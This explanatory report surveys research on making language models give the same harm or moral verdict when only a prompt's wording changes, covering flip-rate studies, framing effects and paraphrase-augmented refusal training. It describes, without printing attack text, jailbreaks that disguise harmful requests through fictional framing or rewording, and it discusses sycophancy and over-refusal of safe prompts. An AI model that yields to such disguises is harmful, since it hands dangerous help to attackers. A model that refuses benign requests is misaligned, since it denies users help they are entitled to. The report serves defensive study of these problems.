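# Training language models to give the same harm verdict when only the wording changes

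## What is a morally irrelevant change, and what would it mean to ignore it?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and many people use one as an assistant. Developers train these assistants to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. People also ask them for moral opinions, such as whether they treated a friend badly. In both roles, a change in wording can change the answer. A model may refuse a request in one phrasing and fulfil it in another, or blame a person in one telling of a quarrel and excuse the same person in the next. Researchers have proposed several kinds of training to prevent this. Most of their experiments concern refusals and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), and few train moral opinions directly. All of these methods depend on some list of differences between prompts that a model should ignore.

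Consider four questions about getting in somewhere.

| Version | Prompt | Right verdict | A model that reacts to "break into" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | How do I break into my own flat? I have no key. | Answer | Refuses |
| Paraphrase | I have no key to my own flat. How can I get in? | Answer | Answers |
| One fact changed | How do I break into my neighbour's flat? I have no key. | Refuse | Refuses |
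| Same alarming words | How do I break into acting? | Answer | Refuses |

A harm verdict is a model's decision on harm, which here means refusing or answering a request and elsewhere means judging a described act acceptable or wrong. The request and its paraphrase share every fact on which the right verdict depends, so the change in wording is morally irrelevant. Invariance means giving the same verdict across all such changes. Replacing "my own" with "my neighbour's" alters less of the sentence than the paraphrase does, but it turns a lockout into a burglary, and a model that changes its verdict in response has sensitivity. The question about acting shares only its verb with the burglary request.

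A model that refuses all four questions is perfectly invariant, but Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refuses every prompt is useless. Their test suite follows the same plan as the table. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts catch models that answer everything, which would get a perfect score on the safe prompts. The team traced the refusals of safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", an excessive response to certain words, which is the fault in the table's last column.

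### The aim in symbols

Write x for a prompt, f(x) for the model's verdict and y(x) for the right verdict. Let T be the set of morally irrelevant changes, and t(x) the prompt after change t. The aim then has two parts:

- f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T
- f(r(x)) = y(r(x)) for every morally relevant change r

The flip rate is the share of changed prompts for which the first equation fails. That equation does not contain y, so a researcher can check it without knowing the right verdict. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, recommend invariance tests for this reason, since many moral questions have no agreed answer. But because the equation omits y, the always-refusing model also satisfies it, as does a model that gives the wrong verdict on x and repeats it on every rewording.

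The equation also applies to successive changes. If t₁ and t₂ both belong to T, then f(t₂(t₁(x))) = f(x), and the same holds for any number of steps. Rewordings that each lose a little meaning can together change a prompt's meaning a lot, so a rule that allows small losses into T also allows large ones.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so they may give different verdicts on the same prompt, which complicates the notation. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, therefore work with rates. They put models into simulated jobs where the model must either act or hold back, write five paraphrases of each situation, and sample 100 decisions per paraphrase at each of five levels of stakes. Their stability score is S = 1 − √(average of σ²/0.30), where σ² is the variance between the paraphrases' action rates at one level of stakes, minus the variance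 expected from sampling noise. The largest possible variance for five paraphrases is 0.30, which occurs when two of them always yield the action and three never do, or the reverse. S is 1 when the paraphrases agree and 0 when they split in that way at every level.

The same team tests sensitivity without presupposing a right answer, by arranging cases in order of severity. In one job, a chemical leak grows from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. As the harm grows, a model may hold its course or switch at some threshold, but it may not swing back and forth. A model that always does the same thing passes both this test and the stability test, so a further condition is used to detect it. In that condition, everyone affected and everyone in authority favours one option, which is sometimes to act and sometimes to hold back. The score is P = 2c − 1, where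 c is the share of cases in which the model picks the favoured option. A model that never varies picks it half the time, so its P is zero. Its overall score is then also zero, because that score is the geometric mean of the four component scores (the fourth root of their product).

A model acquires its f in training. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the wanted answers to a set of prompts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is commonly a second model trained on people's rankings of answers. Refusal training uses either technique on harmful requests, with a refusal as the wanted answer. Röttger and colleagues recount that OpenAI had to do this with GPT-4 because an early version responded helpfully to unsafe prompts.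 These procedures don't specify T, so if the training set holds only one phrasing of each request, the model has to extend the verdict to other phrasings on its own.

### Someone has to choose T

Experimenters must decide which changes are morally irrelevant before they can count a changed verdict as an error, so they can't learn this from the experiment itself. For example, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional stories before moral questions to see whether the mood would affect the answers. They first removed extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because they judged, reasonably, that bereavement could plausibly excuse a person from ordinary duties. They kept milder ones, such as a foul smell.

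Kilov and colleagues require a change in such a test to meet two conditions. It must preserve the morally relevant structure of the case, and it must be capable of affecting a model's response, since stability proves little if the change could never have affected it. They had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to moral vignettes and accepted a new version only if the ratio of moral to non-moral vocabulary fell, as scored with a dictionary of over 3,000 words. Two experts then checked a sample. The experts' check matters more than the dictionary because a morally relevant fact can be stated in neutral words such as "own" and "neighbour's".

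Whether a change is morally relevant also depends on the case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a model to rewrite 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Its trivial changes include changes to the weather, the location and the time of day. The time of day is irrelevant to most quarrels, but it matters in one about a neighbour's drumming. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten quarrels and found the core conflict preserved in all of them, so the procedure probably introduced few morally relevant changes. Still, T is strictly a separate set for each prompt, T(x), and a fixed list of harmless edits only approximates it.

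### Spelling, order, language and person

The order of answer options is the easiest case. Whether "help the victim" is option A or B has no bearing on whether to help. Shaw and colleagues and the context study described below both present the options in both orders and average the results. Averaging corrects the measurement for the model's preference for A but does not remove that preference.

Changes in spelling and punctuation are nearly as clearly irrelevant. Libert and colleagues say that changes of punctuation, wording or tool names should not change a verdict. But spelling can carry information about the author. Childish spelling makes it more likely that a child is asking, and some questions should be answered differently for a child. Changes to tool names are a little harder to treat as irrelevant, because a name may be the only information an AI agent has about what a tool does,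 and a blander name would remove some of it. These concerns carry little weight for most requests, so treating spelling as irrelevant seems the right default.

Whether translation is a morally irrelevant change depends on the type of verdict. Instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous in Welsh, so translation surely belongs in T for requests of that kind. But the language of a question is weak evidence of where a family lives and what counts as an insult there, so translation could reasonably change a verdict on whether someone insulted his mother-in-law. One reply is that a model should ask about local custom, or state its assumption, rather than infer the custom from the language. Much of the research doesn't address this problem because it tests only in English.

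Van Nuenen and Sachdeva switched stories between first and third person in versions designed to keep the conflict unchanged. These versions flipped verdicts in 24.3% of cases, compared with 7.5% for surface edits, though they also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, so person was not the only thing that changed. In their interpretation, the models treat perspective as a cue to the social setting. Human listeners do this too, with some reason, since a person describing his own quarrel has an interest in the outcome and a sensible friend allows for that. But if the facts of the story are taken as given, the teller's interest no longer matters and the verdict should stay the same. In a request, a change of person can remove the intention from the text. For example, "How do I get into a locked flat?" expresses a plan, while "How do burglars get into locked flats?" may come from a worried tenant.

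The same study shows how easily a stylistic cue can introduce a new fact. Its persuasion cues are single remarks added to push the blame one way. In one, the narrator says that most people he has talked to think he overreacted, which gives the model information about other people's opinions but little about the quarrel. In another, he admits that he has reacted this way before, which is a fact about his conduct, and many people would say that a repeated offence is worse than a first one.

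### Context that people think does matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, approach the question from the other side. They chose changes that psychologists know to shift human moral judgement, and asked whether models shift too. Their starting point was an existing collection of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as the rule against killing. In one of them a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the authors reviewed the results by hand:

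- a consequentialist variation, which spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance that it prevents a greater loss of life
- an emotional variation, which describes the victims' suffering vividly
- a relational variation, which replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become "your family"

The final set has 302 base dilemmas with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations. Each of 22 models received every dilemma 60 times, with ten repetitions for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. The measure is the difference in the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action between the variation and the base version.

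Nearly every model moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept strictly to the rules in the base versions moved about as far as the others. In a survey on 20 of the scenarios, 132 people moved in the same direction. They responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to emotion (10.5) and least to explicit consequences (8.3), whereas most of the models responded most to consequences. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with the survey on only 35% of the base scenarios, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-Mini, yet its shifts under the consequentialist and emotional variations tracked the human ones better than GPT-4o-Mini's did.

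Whether the relational variation belongs in T depends on a dispute in ethics. An impartial theory holds that a hostage's life has the same worth whoever is related to him, while ordinary morality holds that parents owe their children more than they owe strangers. The consequentialist variation is relevant if it adds a benefit that the base version lacked, and irrelevant if it only states what a reader could have inferred. The emotional variation is the most doubtful, because GPT-4o was instructed to keep the core outcomes fixed. If the suffering was already part of the story, the screams make it more vivid but don't add a victim.

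A change can affect how people respond without being morally relevant. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. In their own experiments, unpleasant stories unrelated to the dilemma also pushed models towards the rule-breaking option, so some of the shift that Sauter and Schirmer measured in the emotional variation may be a response to unpleasant text in general. Sauter and Schirmer list the lack of a control condition with irrelevant additions among their limitations. Their dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so a shift counts as neither an error nor a success.

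The paper considers three policies. A model could decline all moral dilemmas, but the paper calls this insufficient because users can get round a refusal and many uses require a judgement. It could apply fixed rules whatever the framing, which suits institutions that owe identical treatment to identical cases but risks "contextual blindness", meaning that it treats an urgent necessity like a routine act. Or it could weigh context as people do, but then someone must decide which people it should follow and whether it should copy their partiality as well as their discernment. In the paper's experiments, adding or subtracting a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads) raised or lowered its response to all three kinds of context, while scores on general tests fell by one to three percentage points. The paper suggests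 low sensitivity to context for a legal system and higher sensitivity for a personal assistant. If that is right, T varies with the model's job as well as with the prompt.

### Stated purpose, profession and fiction

Purpose matters when a model judges a described act. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about stealing medicine for a dying child, where it may well choose "justified" over "wrong". The child is part of the story, so the model has no reason to doubt that she exists. But when a user asks for help and adds that he is a nurse, the same sort of information is a claim that anyone could make and the model cannot check.

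Ignoring all such claims would be too strict, since real nurses do ask about lethal doses and a truthful claim is evidence. How much the evidence should count depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the person asking means harm, H the harm an answer would then do, and B the benefit of an answer to an honest person. Answering is the better choice when (1 − p)B > pH, that is, when p < B/(B + H). Suppose, with invented numbers, that naming a profession lowers p from 10% to 2%. If H is four times B, the threshold is 20% and the model should answer with or without the claim. If H is nineteen times B, the threshold is 5% and the model should answer only with the claim. If H is 999 times B, the threshold is 0.1% and the model should refuse either way. So a stated profession belongs in T when the request is for a mass-casualty weapon recipe, but it may not when the question is about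 medication. The claim also becomes weaker evidence once people learn that saying "nurse" gets them an answer, because those who are not nurses will say it too.

Fiction is morally relevant when it changes what a reader could do with the answer, and irrelevant otherwise. Researchers disagree openly about fiction, but this test makes their positions compatible. Röttger and colleagues count a game, a film or an invented character as something that makes a request safe. Their examples include building a weapon in the game Minecraft and blowing up a fake hospital for a film. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats a fictional frame as an irrelevant cue, and its example is a model that refuses to help build a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Instructions for a Minecraft weapon work only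 in Minecraft, but a realistic story about a bomb-maker may contain instructions that work anywhere. A model has to tell these cases apart, which is harder than learning to ignore the word "story".

### Good-faith rewording and disguise

Most people who reword a request don't know that the wording matters, so the model's failures affect them more or less at random. Others reword a request to get around a refusal, which is called jailbreaking. Irpan and colleagues treat both sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance and train against both with pairs of prompts. Each pair has a clean prompt, which is the plain request, and a wrapped prompt, which is the same request with added cues. In the sycophancy pairs, the cue is a user's mistaken opinion, such as a preference for answer A. In the jailbreak pairs, it is text designed to get a harmful request past the model.

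The mathematical aim is the same for good-faith users and attackers, but it is much harder to meet against attackers. For good-faith users, the average over T matters, and a flip rate estimates it. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, so a model that looks very stable on ordinary paraphrases can still be vulnerable. If each rewording has a 2% chance of working and the chances are independent, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

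It is also harder to say whether a change is irrelevant when the new wording disguises the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of one request. A question about erasing evidence from a crime scene gets a refusal, while a vaguer one about getting rid of the stuff at the place before they come gets a request for clarification. The person asking may want the same thing in both cases, but the vaguer version doesn't mention a crime and could come from someone tidying up before guests arrive. Because a model has only the text to go on, it can't give the same verdict on every disguised version of a criminal request without also refusing innocent people who write the same way. Asking what the user means is a better response to the vague version than judging it harmful or harmless.

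For deliberate attacks, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. A model can bring this rate to zero by refusing everything. To guard against this when choosing between versions of a trained model, Irpan and colleagues take the harmonic mean of two scores, one for resisting harmful or misleading prompts and one for helpfulness. The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low.

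## How often do verdicts change when only the wording does?

A flip rate is hard to interpret unless you know how often the model changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Researchers therefore run the unchanged prompt several times and use the share of cases in which the runs disagree as a noise floor. The studies below measure moral verdicts, not refusals, over-refusal or the stability of safety classifiers.

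### Surface edits and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their 2,939 forum quarrels to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed. Each model judged every original three times, and its majority verdict became the reference. The model then judged eleven altered versions once each. A flip is a verdict on an altered version that differs from the reference.

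Three of the alterations are surface edits: removing a background sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding a remark such as one about the weather. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The three runs on the unaltered quarrels disagreed in 4–13% of cases, depending on the model. The study concludes that the surface flips are largely within the noise floor, so many of them might have occurred if the models had reread the original text.

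But the two percentages are not quite comparable, because the noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip is a disagreement between one run and a majority. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a quarrel, and gives the less likely one with probability q. Three runs then disagree with probability 3q(1 − q). When q is small, this is close to 3q, and the probability that one further run differs from the majority is close to q. When q is one half, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2. Randomness alone should therefore produce flips at a rate between one third and two thirds of the noise floor. The third column below applies this estimate to the study's figures.

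| Model | Noise floor | Flips expected from randomness | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% |

Randomness could explain all of DeepSeek V3's surface flips but only a minority of GPT-4.1's. Across the four models, it may well explain most of the 7.5%, and the edits themselves would account for the remaining two to five percentage points or so.

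People also have to check that the rewordings kept the facts. In this study, two reviewers found the core conflict intact in a sample of 100 altered quarrels, but they disagreed about smaller changes. One reviewer judged that the edits had altered something they should have left alone in 19 texts, and the other judged that they had in 8. The reviewers agreed on 75 of the 100 texts, so they flagged only one text in common. The check rules out gross errors, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often small ones slipped in.

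### Average and worst-case scores

A researcher who tests several wordings of each prompt must also decide how to combine the results. Average scoring measures the share of all wordings that get the right verdict. Worst-case scoring counts a prompt as correct only if every wording gets the right verdict.

The average score and the worst-case score can differ greatly. Suppose each prompt has ten wordings and a model's verdicts are right on 95% of all wordings. If the errors are independent, the model is right on all ten wordings of a prompt with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they aren't independent, the worst-case score could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the errors are on the same 5% of prompts, and 50% if no prompt has more than one error.

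Flips were concentrated in some of the forum quarrels. Four models judged each quarrel under three surface edits, giving it twelve chances to flip. If flips were independent and occurred at a rate of 7.5%, about 39% of quarrels (0.925¹²) would have had none. In fact, 59% had none. The other 41% flipped for at least one model after at least one trivial edit, which sounds much worse than 7.5% but describes the same data.

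Verdicts flip most often in cases that are hard for models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 verdicts on each of 200 unaltered quarrels. The more a model's verdicts on a quarrel varied, the more they tended to flip when the text was altered, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. Verdicts that blamed both sides or neither flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. A test made up of easy cases will therefore understate how often a model's verdicts flip.

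### A different narrator or different instructions

Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Randomness cannot explain this rate, and in 37.9% of the quarrels the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped after a change of viewpoint. Apart from the dispute over whether viewpoint is morally irrelevant, some of the flips may come from new answer options, because the retold versions came with their own instructions, which replaced the forum's labels with plainer ones such as "in the wrong".

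Changing the instructions can change a model's verdict even when the story stays the same. On 100 unaltered quarrels, 22.8% of verdicts changed when models were asked to explain before giving a verdict rather than after. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The effect of this move varied widely between models, changing 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Across a larger sample of 1,200 texts, most of them altered versions, any two of these structured formats produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases on average.

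These figures are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits, because the sample contains an unusually large share of cases whose verdicts change easily. Its 1,200 texts include equal numbers of four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame only the other party, and those are the most stable. The study also gives no separate noise floor for the sample. The format probably matters more than surface edits, but perhaps not three times as much.

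The researchers also removed the instructions and let the models reply freely. About half of the verdicts then changed. That number deserves little weight, because another model sorted the free replies into verdicts, and it agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a check sample.

The study's six persuasion cues, some of which are arguably evidence, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. A cue could have the opposite of its intended effect. In one quarrel, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed no one. When his closing question became a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four switched to blaming him.

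Translation changes the wording much more. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 open models against judgements collected from people in each of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores measure agreement with local opinion, not how often verdicts change.

### Irrelevant stories before the question

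Shaw and colleagues placed emotional stories before moral questions. The stories came from a set of 60 distractors, 30 stories and 30 photographs, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In the main test, each scenario had one option that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it, and the team measured how much probability the model gave to the first.

The study's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, in scenarios where the right choice is obvious, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Compared with no story, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right choice by more than 30 percentage points on average, but pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, the largest drop for any model was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's shift came from the presence of extra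 text rather than its mood. The shift is still a failure of invariance, because a story about getting ready for work is as irrelevant to the choice as one about a bad smell.

A shift in probability also doesn't always flip the verdict. If a model's probability of making a particular choice drops 30 points, from 95% to 65%, the model still usually makes that choice.

The effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study. Unpleasant stories made it significantly less likely to follow the rule in the obvious scenarios, but they had no significant effect on its judgements of 500 everyday actions or 250 forum quarrels. Photographs, tested only on two small models, moved the probabilities by less than two points. An instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and made it larger in two of the small models. A reliable instruction would have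 been a much simpler remedy than the training methods in the rest of this report.

### "Should" and "should not"

Some rewordings should reverse the answer without changing the verdict. A person who agrees that a man should rob a shop has to disagree that he should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used this fact to test 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob. The models read a statement that he should or should not rob the shop, and had to reply "agree" or "disagree" before giving reasons. Each model answered each version 30 times.

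The study counts a reply as endorsing an act if the model agrees with a "should" statement or disagrees with a "should not" statement. Four small open models endorsed the acts 24% of the time with "should" and 77% of the time with "should not". Their rate reached 100% with a more complicated negative statement that also mentioned the man's goal. When "should" was simply changed to "should not", the rate rose from 25% to 34% for eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for four models from Chinese developers.

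The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements in either form. Because the scoring counts disagreement with a "should not" statement as endorsement of the act, they appeared to favour robbery when they did not. Human coders read 198 replies. Of the 102 that the automatic count treated as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the model's own reasons opposed the act. The coders estimated that support across all models fell from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", whereas the automatic count, averaged over the 16 models, rose from about 28% to 42%. The coded sample is small, but it shows that the large swings are an upper limit on how much the models' moral views changed.

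The instability is real, and some commercial models share it. On the robbery dilemma, the American models' apparent endorsement rose from 40% to 98% when the statement was negated. Averaged over all the dilemmas, pairs of models agreed 73% of the time about "should" statements but only 59% of the time about "should not" statements. Random sampling did not cause the swings. When the researchers made seven of the models deterministic, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer, the models were no less sensitive to the framing.

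### What a yes-no question measures

A model that keeps saying "no" could be reacting to the word, to where it appears or to the act of affirming something. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences with 1.35 million queries about 20 dilemmas. The basic test asks the model whether it approves of an act and, separately, whether it opposes the act. Let d be the probability that the model supports the act when "yes" means support, minus the probability that it supports the act when "no" means support. If the change in wording doesn't affect the model's verdict, d is zero.

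Huang measured d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂). The first value splits exactly into two parts:

d₁ = ½(d₁ + d₂) + ½(d₁ − d₂)

The effect of the word "yes" is the same in both orders, so it appears in the first part. The effect of the first position favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so it appears in the second part. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest bias, with d₁ = −0.91. The word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21, so the model leaned towards "no" and towards the option printed last. d₂ was therefore −0.49, so reversing the printed order nearly halved the apparent bias.

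A second design replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant yes. This revealed a preference for affirming the question whichever label meant yes. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had a d₁ of only −0.08 and would pass an ordinary yes-no test, but its preference for affirming was +0.42 on a scale that ends at 1. But the result depends on how one reverses the question. The main test does so by changing one verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question instead, the preference fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

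These biases were strongest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, which is also where verdicts flipped most in the forum quarrels. But randomness explains much less here than it does for surface edits. On rating-scale versions of the questions, differences between repeated runs accounted for only about 10% of the variation between equivalent forms in the typical configuration.

Letting the models answer in their own words almost eliminated the problem. A second model then read each answer and recorded the decision, and two of these readers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The decisions also correlated strongly with the rating-scale results (a median of 0.87). Free replies were sorted poorly in the forum study, probably because it gave the models no instruction, whereas Huang asked them to state a decision. Much of the instability in yes-no tests therefore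 comes from the answer format, and training a model to be consistent on such a test could change how it uses the word "no" without changing its judgement.

### Does thinking first help?

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared this "thinking" mode with instant answers in five models, using 100 scenarios and three runs of each. Ten of the scenarios appeared in two wordings with the same meaning.

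| Model | Same verdict on both wordings, instant | Same verdict on both wordings, thinking | Verdicts that changed between modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9% |

Madur concludes that these models are highly robust to paraphrase. The results are encouraging, but ten pairs are too few to establish this for any one model. A model that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs would still give matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs about 38% of the time. Repeated runs changed the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so a single flipped pair may be noise. Madur wrote the scenarios himself, and no independent panel checked them.

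For the same reasons, the table cannot show whether thinking helps with paraphrases. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude may have kept its verdicts because it did so little extra thinking.

The other studies give mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes verdicts more consistent. In Huang's tests, reasoning brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero, but Sonnet 4.6 remained biased towards "no". Across Elkins and Chun's four framings, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates was 0.20 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 0.47 for the non-reasoning version. In the distractor experiments, reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but didn't remove it. Four reasoning models still had a flip rate of 19.4% on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's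 1,200 texts. Reasoning may correct a bias towards a particular answer word, but it doesn't settle cases with arguments on both sides.

### Which models the studies cover

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-72B; reasoning models o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B |
| Shaw and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, GPT-4.1; Qwen3-VL-4B for photographs |
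| Elkins and Chun | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; three GPT-5 models (5.1, 5.2 and mini); Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning; Gemini 3 Flash; Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2; the small open models Phi-4-mini, Granite-3.3-2B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B |
| Huang | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna; Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
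| Madur | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash |

The figures of 7.5% and 24.3% describe models that developers have since replaced several times. Among these studies, only Madur's ten pairs directly test paraphrases on more recent models. Huang's study includes the newest models in the table (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna), but it varies the form of the question, not the story. Its newer models were not consistently steadier than its older ones. Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but with reasoning off, the word, the position and the label all affected its answers.

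## What do added paraphrases and counterfactual pairs teach a model?

The most direct way to make a model ignore wording is to train it on several wordings of the same request. Paraphrase augmentation does this by adding reworded copies of training prompts with the same label, so every version of a burglary request comes with a refusal. A counterfactual pair consists of two nearly identical prompts that differ in one chosen feature, and the label changes only if that feature matters morally. The earlier questions about breaking into a neighbour's flat and one's own form such a pair, and pairs like this are meant to teach the model to respond to morally relevant differences. The experiments below train refusals or simple text classifiers, not verdicts on described acts, so they are only indirect evidence about moral judgement.

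### From one prompt to many

Developers generate rewordings of the training examples and check that each one keeps the original's meaning and label. They then fine-tune the model on the enlarged set and test it on kinds of rewording that the set left out.

A second language model usually writes the rewordings. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. The researchers had GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B disguise plain harmful requests, using two to seven techniques per request, drawn from about 5,700 that they had found in real chatbot conversations. They gave each disguised request the same refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain version.

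The rewriting prompt in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) has three levels. The first keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. Only the first level reliably produces paraphrases, because dropping an entity, such as the neighbour who owns the flat, could change the meaning.

The WildJailbreak team used two classifiers to check the rewordings. One removed prompts that had drifted off topic, and the other removed prompts that were no longer harmful. Without the second check, a harmless prompt could enter the training set paired with a refusal, which would train the model to refuse harmless requests.

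Checks can also remove prompts that the model needs. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. They told the model to refuse each harmful prompt and kept the response only if a safety classifier recognised it as a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (about 20%) produced no acceptable refusal and would have been dropped from the training set. The team says these may be the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 79 prompts.

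### The alarming word

Paraphrases alone are not enough, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a training set has 100 harmful prompts, 80 of them containing an alarming phrase such as "break into", and 100 benign prompts, 5 of them containing it. A developer first adds 60 harmful paraphrases without the phrase, then 90 benign prompts with it.

| Training set | Harmful prompts with / without the word | Benign prompts with / without the word | Harmful share with the word | Harmful share without the word |
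|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 / 20 | 5 / 95 | 80 of 85 (94%) | 20 of 115 (17%) |
| Paraphrases added | 80 / 80 | 5 / 95 | 80 of 85 (94%) | 80 of 175 (46%) |
| Paraphrases and benign prompts added | 80 / 80 | 95 / 95 | 80 of 175 (46%) | 80 of 175 (46%) |

The paraphrases teach the model that a prompt without "break into" may still be harmful. But 94% of the prompts that contain the phrase still call for a refusal, so a model that refuses all of them is usually right. Once the developer also adds the benign prompts that contain the phrase, harm is equally likely with and without it, and the phrase no longer helps the model predict the label.

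Either addition alone could make the word appear at the same rate in harmful and benign prompts, but only in much larger amounts. Using only paraphrases, the developer would need 1,500. The set would then have 1,600 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, and a model could be right 94% of the time by refusing everything. Using only benign prompts, the developer would need 375, and 83% of the set would be benign.

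Many features of a real prompt, such as its length, politeness or fictional setting, could become false cues for the verdict, as the alarming word can. Balancing them one at a time would be impractical, but a counterfactual pair balances many at once, because everything the two prompts share appears once with a refusal and once with an answer. In the flat example, "break into", "flat" and the question form appear with both labels, so only the ownership of the flat predicts the label.

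### Editing one thing at a time

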